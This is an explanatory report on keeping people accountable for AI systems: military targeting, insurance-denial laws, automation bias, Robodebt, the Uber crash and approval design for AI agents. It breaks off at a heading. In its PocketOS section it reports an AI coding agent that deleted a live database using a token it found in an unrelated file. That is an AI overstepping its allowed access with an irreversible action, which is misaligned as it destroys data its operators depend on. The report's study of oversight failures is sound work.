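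Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and those limits don't apply to what the Pentagon does with other companies' models. A single supplier's refusal is therefore a weak way to enforce the principle, at least where the customer has alternatives. If every leading supplier insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have less choice, but a few companies would then be setting military policy together, which would strengthen Hegseth's objection.

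### NSPM-11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, while both lawsuits were pending. In it, the White House tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster, buy from several suppliers, test what they buy, and keep accountability inside the chain of command.

The memorandum's sentence on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answer for avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for respecting the Constitution and privacy law. It does not cover the choice of targets or add to the duties commanders already have under the law of war when they order a strike. Nothing else in the memorandum requires anyone to answer for each decision to kill.

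The memorandum also leaves enforcement to superiors. In Bovens's terms, a commander's forum is the next officer up, and the last forum inside the government is the president. Superiors can demand information quickly and dismiss people, but they may have ordered the action they are judging or pressed for it to happen fast. Outsiders cannot bypass them by suing under the memorandum, because it states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government or its officials.

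The memorandum's rules for suppliers are firmer. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, even if they are subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. One of the policies is that no company may be able to block, disable or degrade a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

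It is unclear how this affects usage limits like Anthropic's, because the memorandum does not mention them and Lin found that Anthropic had no power to disable anything. Taken literally, the policy fits OpenAI's agreement less well, because OpenAI runs the model itself and can update the safety software around it, though the Pentagon could say it approved this arrangement by signing the contract. Since agency heads decide what counts as a pattern of conduct, a cautious supplier may prefer not to ask for any limits.

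The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. That guidance had prohibited, among other uses, removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also commits to keeping humans involved in those actions, but it is executive policy too, and another president could drop it as easily.

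Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, assessed the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz saw more continuity than change and said that experts from both parties had long favored a human chain of accountability. He questioned whether this White House would carry it out, since such a framework "only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances." Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum had settled who controls a system after delivery but not who decides which uses are allowed. He wanted Congress to decide that, and to put the new rules on weapons and surveillance into law.

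The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) was harsher, saying the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. A public record of how often commanders have been held accountable for their use of AI would help settle the matter, but the memorandum does not call for one.

### Insurance denials and the EU's Article 14

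Legislators have found it easier to agree on enforcement in health insurance, where several US states now require a clinician to make or review certain denials. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead sets out how people must be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing, credit and public benefits.

| Law | What a person must do | What software may do | Start date |
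|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A physician or other qualified clinician decides whether to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | Assist the clinician | January 2025 |
| Texas, SB 815 | Make any decision against the patient | Handle administrative work and detect fraud, but not make such a decision even in part | September 2025 |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director reviews each denial based on medical necessity and uses independent judgment | Advise, but the director may not rely on its recommendation alone | July 2026 |
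| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Decide, under human oversight | December 2027 for most listed uses |

The state laws apply the strong version of the principle to one kind of decision, and they come from both parties. Josh Becker, a Democrat, sponsored California's law, and Republicans Charles Schwertner and Julie Willoughby sponsored those in Texas and Arizona. Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, signed Willoughby's bill. Maryland and Nebraska passed related laws in 2025. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll cited in Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, 71% of Americans said they would not be comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. The share was 64% among Republicans and 80% among Democrats.

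One likely reason for the agreement is that the state is regulating someone else. An insurance commissioner who enforces these laws has no stake in the denials, whereas the Pentagon has to enforce limits on its own weapons. Medicine also already has forums for accountability. A licensing board can call on a physician to explain a decision, and a patient can appeal, often while treatment would still help. Insurers bear most of the cost, at least at first, although they may pass some of it on in higher premiums.

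The state laws have a large gap because states generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves. Those plans fall under federal law and cover most Americans who get insurance through work. A patient's right to have a clinician decide can therefore depend on how an employer pays for its plan.

Article 14 is broader but mostly follows the middle version. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, decide not to use it, reverse its decisions and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 comes close to the strong version only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces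 in a crowd to a watch list, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers the pricing of health insurance and eligibility for public healthcare, but does not clearly cover a private insurer's refusal to pay for a particular treatment, which is what the American laws address. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not apply to software like Maven. But a company that fails to meet its requirements for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

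Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay gives companies time to prepare and standards bodies time to finish their work, but people subject to these systems will wait longer for protection. Both approaches also depend on the person in charge being able to do the job properly, which a law cannot guarantee.

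### Voters and leaders

Surveys from the University of Maryland suggest that ordinary Republicans and Democrats agree on much more than the principle. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults, conducted between July 30 and August 7, 2025, that repeated questions from February 2024. Most of the proposals concerned AI that makes decisions with a large effect on people's lives, in areas like healthcare, banking and hiring.

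| Share in favor | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI must pass a test before anyone uses it | 76% | 88% | 84% | 81% |
| The government may audit it and require fixes | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Companies must disclose how they trained it if the government asks | 67% | 81% | 77% | 76% |
| The US should work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 77% | 85% | 75% | 77% |

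By 2025 the parties were within four points of each other on all four proposals. For the first three, Republican support had risen by 8 to 10 points and Democratic support had fallen by 4 to 7. Chance could explain some of this because the party samples are small, but the presidency also changed hands between the two surveys, and some people may trust government tests more when their own party runs them.

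Respondents read a briefing and the best arguments on each side before they answered, so the results show what people think after considering a question. They may predict opinion in a fair debate better than in an election campaign. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation, but even more found the arguments for it convincing. The sample came from volunteer panels, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.

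Support for the treaty is the most surprising result, because the treaty combines the strong version of the principle with outside enforcement. In the 2024 wording, a human would have to decide whether a weapon fires, and a UN agency would inspect member countries' weapons. Three-quarters of Republicans still supported a treaty in 2025, a few months before the Trump administration voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

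Republicans were less supportive of a ban in the ITIF survey, where 34% said that AI-controlled weapons should be banned and 48% said that the United States must develop them to stay ahead of its adversaries. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a treaty would also bind those adversaries. If so, many Republican voters object more to the United States accepting a limit alone than to the limit itself.

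The Anthropic dispute also divided voters less than it divided politicians. Among Republicans who had heard of it, 44% thought penalizing the company was necessary for national security and 39% called it government overreach, even though Hegseth had already publicly criticized the company's position. Among everyone who had heard of it, 50% called it overreach and 35% called it necessary. ITIF's press release attributes these last two figures to Americans in general. The survey took place two days before Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties, and Republican opinion may have hardened since.

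The split over enforcement seems sharper among leaders than among voters. But voters also divided clearly by party over emergency powers, and leaders of both parties have supported some of the same rules, including the Senate committee's text and the insurance laws. Voters disagree most about whether a company may refuse the military or the government may force it to comply. They disagree least about testing and audits, which do not require them to choose between the Pentagon and a technology company. Congress could start there, but it would also have to name an official to answer for the results, because a test does not make anyone accountable for what happens after a system passes.

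## What happens when a person approves but does not control

People who must approve an AI system's output often miss its errors, and they may still take the blame for them. How many errors they catch depends on how many cases they review, how long they get for each, whether they can see information the system did not use, and what happens to them when they disagree with it.

### How approval becomes empty

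Suppose an officer must review 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes ten minutes. The officer has time to check at most 48 of them properly, so most will get little more than a glance.

With experience, a glance comes to seem good enough. If the software is right 99% of the time, the 240 recommendations contain two or three errors. An officer who approves everything is also right 99% of the time, and a supervisor who looks only at the approvals cannot tell that officer from a careful one.

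More time would not help much if the officer's screen showed only the record the software used. The officer could confirm that the software read the record correctly, but not that the record was true. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check independently.

Disagreeing also tends to take more effort and carry more personal risk than agreeing. Approval takes one click, while a refusal may require written reasons and hold up everyone who is waiting. The delay is obvious and easily traced to the officer if the recommendation was sound, whereas a wrongly approved recommendation may take months to surface, and the officer can then reply that everyone relied on the same software. Even an officer with doubts may find it safer to approve.

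*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how these problems make one another worse. People whose job is to click a button lose track of the situation, so they are less ready to step in. They ignore important warnings when there are too many, and long reliance on a system erodes the skill they would need to overrule it. The paper synthesizes earlier research, so it explains how these failures could be connected but does not measure how often they are.

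### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced the bias to how people divide their attention (cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026).

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

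| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, so the results don't measure how often a real product would mislead people.

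Training people to use AI does not seem to stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model-Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course. Physicians who received sound AI advice on six written cases scored about 85%, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six scored about 73%. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the drop on them was about 24 percentage points, twice the difference between the averages.

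Explanations have not reliably solved the problem either. In a 2023 experiment with 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI predictions cut diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When clinicians also saw images showing what the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by about 9 points. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result. After physicians saw a biased answer, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and revealing the model's reasoning did not help. That study's estimate is very imprecise, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

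*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared medical experts' estimates of the share of tumor cells in tissue samples before and after they saw AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger. If this holds elsewhere, giving reviewers more time may limit the damage from bad advice without making them much better at resisting it.

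AI advice can help on average and still do harm when it is wrong. The average gain does little to offset that harm if it is irreversible. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reported both the gain and the harm among physicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided.

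Results outside medicine are more mixed. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. But *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. Some apparent overtrust in machines may therefore be a general habit of accepting expert advice.

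Programmers can be overconfident too. Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. With AI agents, many people stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

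People also pass up good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis, although GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than physicians who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but physicians and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In the review inequality, this means a reviewer can both catch too few errors and block too many sound answers.

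### How oversight can protect a flawed system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Most of them rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which Green argued people cannot do reliably.

Green's more original claim is that these policies can do harm. An agency that faces doubts about an algorithm's accuracy or fairness can reply that a person makes the final decision. That reply removes much of the pressure to fix or abandon the algorithm, even if the person cannot correct its errors. When an error gets through, the agency can blame whoever approved it.

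This argument shows that an agency should not count a reviewer as a safeguard without evidence that the review works. Green wanted agencies to produce that evidence before they adopt an algorithm. Agencies would not necessarily do better without reviewers, since a weak check may still catch some errors.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was unlawful, but it continued past several points at which people could have stopped it. It used a simple formula, not AI, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took the person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The formula would spread that A$26,000 over the whole year, so the person would appear to have earned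 A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and to owe money.

A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 on how this continued. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not fit the law, but the proposal ministers approved in 2015 did not mention the problem. Holmes found that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denied. The online system later asked welfare recipients to confirm their yearly income, and many did so without knowing how the government would use the figure. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was creating false debts, but she had no power to stop it.

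Members of an appeals tribunal did identify the flaw, ruling repeatedly from 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The rulings were unpublished, and the government did not appeal them. It kept using the formula on everyone else. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, according to a 2021 judgment by Justice Bernard Murphy.

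Green's critique fits most of this history, because closer attention from clerks would not have corrected the formula. The tribunal is an important exception. Its members reached the right answer because they could demand evidence and did not work for the agency, but they could cancel only the debt in the case before them.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can protect a technological system in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. This is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, because someone is blamed, but it is the wrong person or only one of the people responsible.

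One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light showed only whether the plant had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling, and many accounts emphasized their mistake.

The death of Elaine Herzberg fits Elish's description only in part. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major crashes, reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report:

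- 5.6 seconds before impact, the software detected Herzberg but did not recognize a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other," and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point, to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, the pause ended. The car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.
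- 0.02 seconds before impact, Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel.

An alert a fifth of a second before a crash comes too late for anyone to intervene. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car and, about five months before the crash, had reduced the crew from two people to one. The company recorded its operators on video but rarely checked whether they were watching the road.

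But Vasquez could have seen the road without the alert. The agency found that she had been looking at her phone and that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their declining attention as contributing factors.

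The criminal cases did not reflect that division of responsibility. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Other prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. It was reasonable to hold her accountable for looking away. But the people who chose the one-second pause and the smaller crew never had to justify those choices in criminal court, although these affected every car in the program.

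### The hearing on military AI

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified in September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the U.S. House of Representatives. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She said that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognize a wrong recommendation in time. She added that in many situations the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

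Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, pointed out that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs. An operator who has seen a system succeed many times may therefore have less reason than that experience suggests to trust it in a slightly different situation. Chapa also said it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation.

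Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against blaming AI for everything. AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in satellite images, and commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm they will accept.

These were expert opinions, and the Pentagon publishes little that could be used to test them. The law requires it to report civilian casualties each year but not to state whether AI contributed. In May, its inspector general found that the Pentagon's program for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data system, and that the senior committee in charge had stopped meeting.

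### AI's part in the Minab strike

The UN mission concluded that American forces hit the school in Minab. A preliminary military inquiry reached the same conclusion, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The mission also found that failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, it concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds," is lower than a criminal court would require.

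The role of AI is less certain. The reports that Maven recommended the site and that some staff relied on it too heavily come from unnamed officials, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to the Hindustan Times. The New Indian Express points out that nothing published so far establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

Military Times reported in March that Maven used Claude to rank targets and to draft a legal justification for each strike. No public account shows what, if anything, Claude produced about the school. If it did draft a justification from the outdated record, that document would not have given the officer who approved the strike an independent source of information.

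The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to find targets at the start of the war. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

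This is consistent with the earlier reports that an analyst's note about the site never reached the targeting database, since a commander could have known that a record was old without knowing that the building had become a school. But it would change what the case shows about approval. Commanders who went ahead despite a warning would have passed up a chance to catch the error, so they would bear much more responsibility than reviewers who saw only the old record.

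The UN mission found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while American officials have described an outdated label. Both accounts could be true, but only the Pentagon's records can show what the approving officer saw.

Those records may not become public soon. Cohen reported in July that investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that military leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows such a strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review and was taking longer because the failures went back years. President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

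### When human review works

Human reviewers do catch many errors in some settings. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and the pathologists replaced a better diagnosis with the AI's error in 12 of them. That is 0.2% of all assisted observations but 10% of those with a wrong prediction. The second figure is a better measure of the review because reviewers can only catch an error when the AI makes one. These pathologists still resisted bad advice much better than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

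Evidence from ordinary practice is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of their patients with notes by physicians who did not. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot. But the same result could occur if physicians paid the chatbot little attention, so it does not show that they caught its errors.

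Review seems most likely to work under these conditions:

- The reviewer knows the task well enough to reach a judgment without the system. After a wrong suggestion, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones.
- The reviewer has relevant information that the system did not use, such as a recent image of the target.
- There is time to use that information. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* describes, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, but the physicians took longer.
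- The reviewer can refuse without being punished for the delay, and a refusal stops the action.
- The reviewer finds out later which decisions were wrong, and so can learn when to distrust the system.

The experiments support the first condition best. The case for the others rests more on failures like Robodebt and on reasoning about what a reviewer needs, and few studies have tested them together.

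The September hearing opened with a case that met several of these conditions, although it did not involve AI. In 2004, an Army squad leader named Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the man's face, had a moment to think about what it meant, and had the authority to keep his soldiers from shooting. An officer who approves a list of coordinates at a distant headquarters may have the same authority but no view of the people targeted and no time to think.

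## How organizations put the principle into practice

For someone to be accountable for an AI system's actions, an organization has to settle before the system runs what it can do, who answers for each kind of action, and which actions must wait for a person. Taking dangerous permissions away from the system often protects more than adding reviewers, because it leaves the reviewers few enough requests to check properly. The work has eight steps:

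1. List every action the system can take.
2. Sort the actions by how far people can undo them.
3. Name an owner for each class of action.
4. Give the owner the power to refuse.
5. Decide which actions wait for approval.
6. Give the reviewer evidence that the system did not write.
7. Keep records of what the system did and what the reviewer saw.
8. Review failures, with consequences.

These steps draw on official guidance and documented failures. There is little evidence yet on how well they work together.

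### How PocketOS lost its database

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows why the list comes first. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token (which works like a password for software) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. The cloud provider, Railway, carried out the deletion at once without asking for confirmation.

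The agent had been given safety rules in writing. The one it quoted afterward forbade destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover storage volumes. Even a better rule might have failed, because an agent can ignore instructions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, therefore recommends blocking an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

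The first step would have prevented the deletion if PocketOS had listed what each token the agent could reach allowed, then removed this one. Crane could not easily have made that list from memory. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, conceded that the company's setup page did not make clear how much access a token provided. To find out, PocketOS would have had to test the token on data it did not need. IMDA similarly advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work.

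Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replies that customers could restrict a token to a single project or environment. Both may be right. A token for the test environment would have protected the live data, but web domains usually belong to the live service, and none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists can be restricted to one kind of action.

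Railway eventually recovered the data, though more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that both companies confirmed the recovery.

### Listing and sorting the actions

For some agents, an organization cannot list every possible action. IMDA notes that an agent that operates a whole computer can do anything a person could do with the same screen and keyboard. In that case, the organization can list the accounts and files the agent can reach and limit its access to those the task needs.

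Sorting comes next. Dayos, a software company whose case study appears in the framework, scored each type of request to its IT help desk by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The scores produced three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Act without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits of a sample |
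| Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes | Nothing |

The system is simple enough for staff to remember, but the first tier seems too permissive. Staff can reset a password again in seconds, but they cannot take back information that an impostor read after the first reset. Access requests carry the same risk. Dayos could keep most of the speed by letting the agent reset passwords only after a separate identity check.

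An organization that sorts an agent's actions by how easily they can be reversed also has to consider their effects outside the organization. IMDA points out that a change is harder to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. An agent can move an internal meeting without much harm, but it cannot take back an email that a customer has read.

### Naming an owner

Britain's Senior Managers regime for banks is probably the best existing model for naming who is accountable. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, regulators have had to approve a bank's most senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank must also keep a map of these responsibilities, which makes gaps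 easier to see. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but only if they can show the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Regulators can hold individual managers accountable for technology failures, as they did at TSB. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier was ready to run the system. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who adopts an AI agent because the vendor says it is safe would be in a similar position.

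Under the reasonable steps test, managers can defend themselves by showing what they checked. This gives them some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone and a reason to keep good records. But regulators have rarely fined a senior manager under the regime, so the threat may be small.

The Pentagon places accountability much lower in the organization. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a September instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), makes developers and "development teams" fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code they produce with AI. Developers must treat this code as "unverified input" and give it the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. Using AI also does not absolve the government of responsibility for the result. The instruction does not apply to early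 research software until the military starts to buy or use it.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, read the wording as suggesting that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly. But the instruction does not specify whether that means the developer or the team, so each could blame the other after a failure. Its rules on AI also include no penalty and no minimum time for a review. A developer with a tight deadline could be held responsible for code that nobody had time to read. A rule closer to the British one would also name the manager who set the deadline.

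Singapore leaves the choice of owner to each organization. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity and tying that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only the human user satisfies the principle, since neither a department nor another agent is an identified person. The framework gives a better example from the accounting firm PwC, where a system that drafts internal reports has a "use case owner" who is accountable for whether the use is appropriate and whether people oversee it properly. Other teams advise on risk, maintain the software and check the drafts, and the owner has to know that someone is doing each part.

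### The power to refuse

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability must stay with someone who has both decisive control over a system's results and an informed understanding of them. A junior employee who understands the system but cannot stop it would therefore not qualify.

They also propose a method for finding such mismatches before a system goes into use. Analysts compare how the system behaves with what each person involved can see and do, then write a requirement for every gap. In a trial, experts rated these requirements higher than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, and nobody has yet validated the method on a real industrial project.

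The person accountable for a decision has the power to refuse only if a refusal stops the action. The software must enforce the refusal, and that person must be able to withdraw the AI system's access without asking the people who want the work done. Pay also matters, because someone whose bonus depends on the number of requests completed has a reason to approve doubtful ones.

Rejecting an action should also take no more effort than approving it. IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action, so either choice takes the same effort.

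### Choosing what waits for approval

Singapore's framework is among the most detailed official guides to approval steps for AI agents. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and recommends that an agent stop for a person in four situations:

- The stakes are high, as with a final decision in healthcare or law.
- The action is irreversible, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
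- The agent's behavior is unusual, for example if it picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- The user has asked for a stop, for example on purchases above a certain price.

A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, since a reviewer who receives pages of logs is unlikely to read them. If the agent proposes a complicated plan, the reviewer should be able to edit it, not just accept or reject it.

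The number of approvals matters as much as their design. Suppose a firm's agents make 600 requests a day and one reviewer has six hours to check them, which leaves 36 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, 600 checks take 60 hours, so the firm needs ten reviewers or must cut the requests to 60. It could also sort the requests in Dayos's proportions, so that 360 would go ahead without a reviewer, 180 would wait for one, and people would handle the other 60 themselves.

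| Approach | Requests to review | Time for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reviews everything | 600 | 36 seconds | 1 |
| The firm hires enough reviewers | 600 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| The firm sorts requests into tiers | 180 | 6 minutes | 3 |
| The firm keeps one reviewer and cuts the requests | 60 | 6 minutes | 1 |

These are minimums, because reviewers with no spare time fall behind whenever several requests arrive together. The firm in the third row also has to pay people to do the 60 tasks it took from the agents. But sorting reduces the number of reviewers needed by seven, which should easily justify the effort of doing it well.

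Some products make fewer approval requests by letting one approval cover later actions. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. A permanent approval is a limit set in advance (the middle version of the principle), because nobody reviews the later uses. That is reasonable for commands that read documentation but dangerous for commands that delete files. As a useful exception, CodeBuddy asks again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved that type of command.

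Accountability requires more than an approval step. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch notice from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes making humans accountable as defining the points at which they must give approval. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a forum to answer to and possible consequences. The framework is guidance, so companies that adopt it have to supply both.

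### Evidence the system did not write

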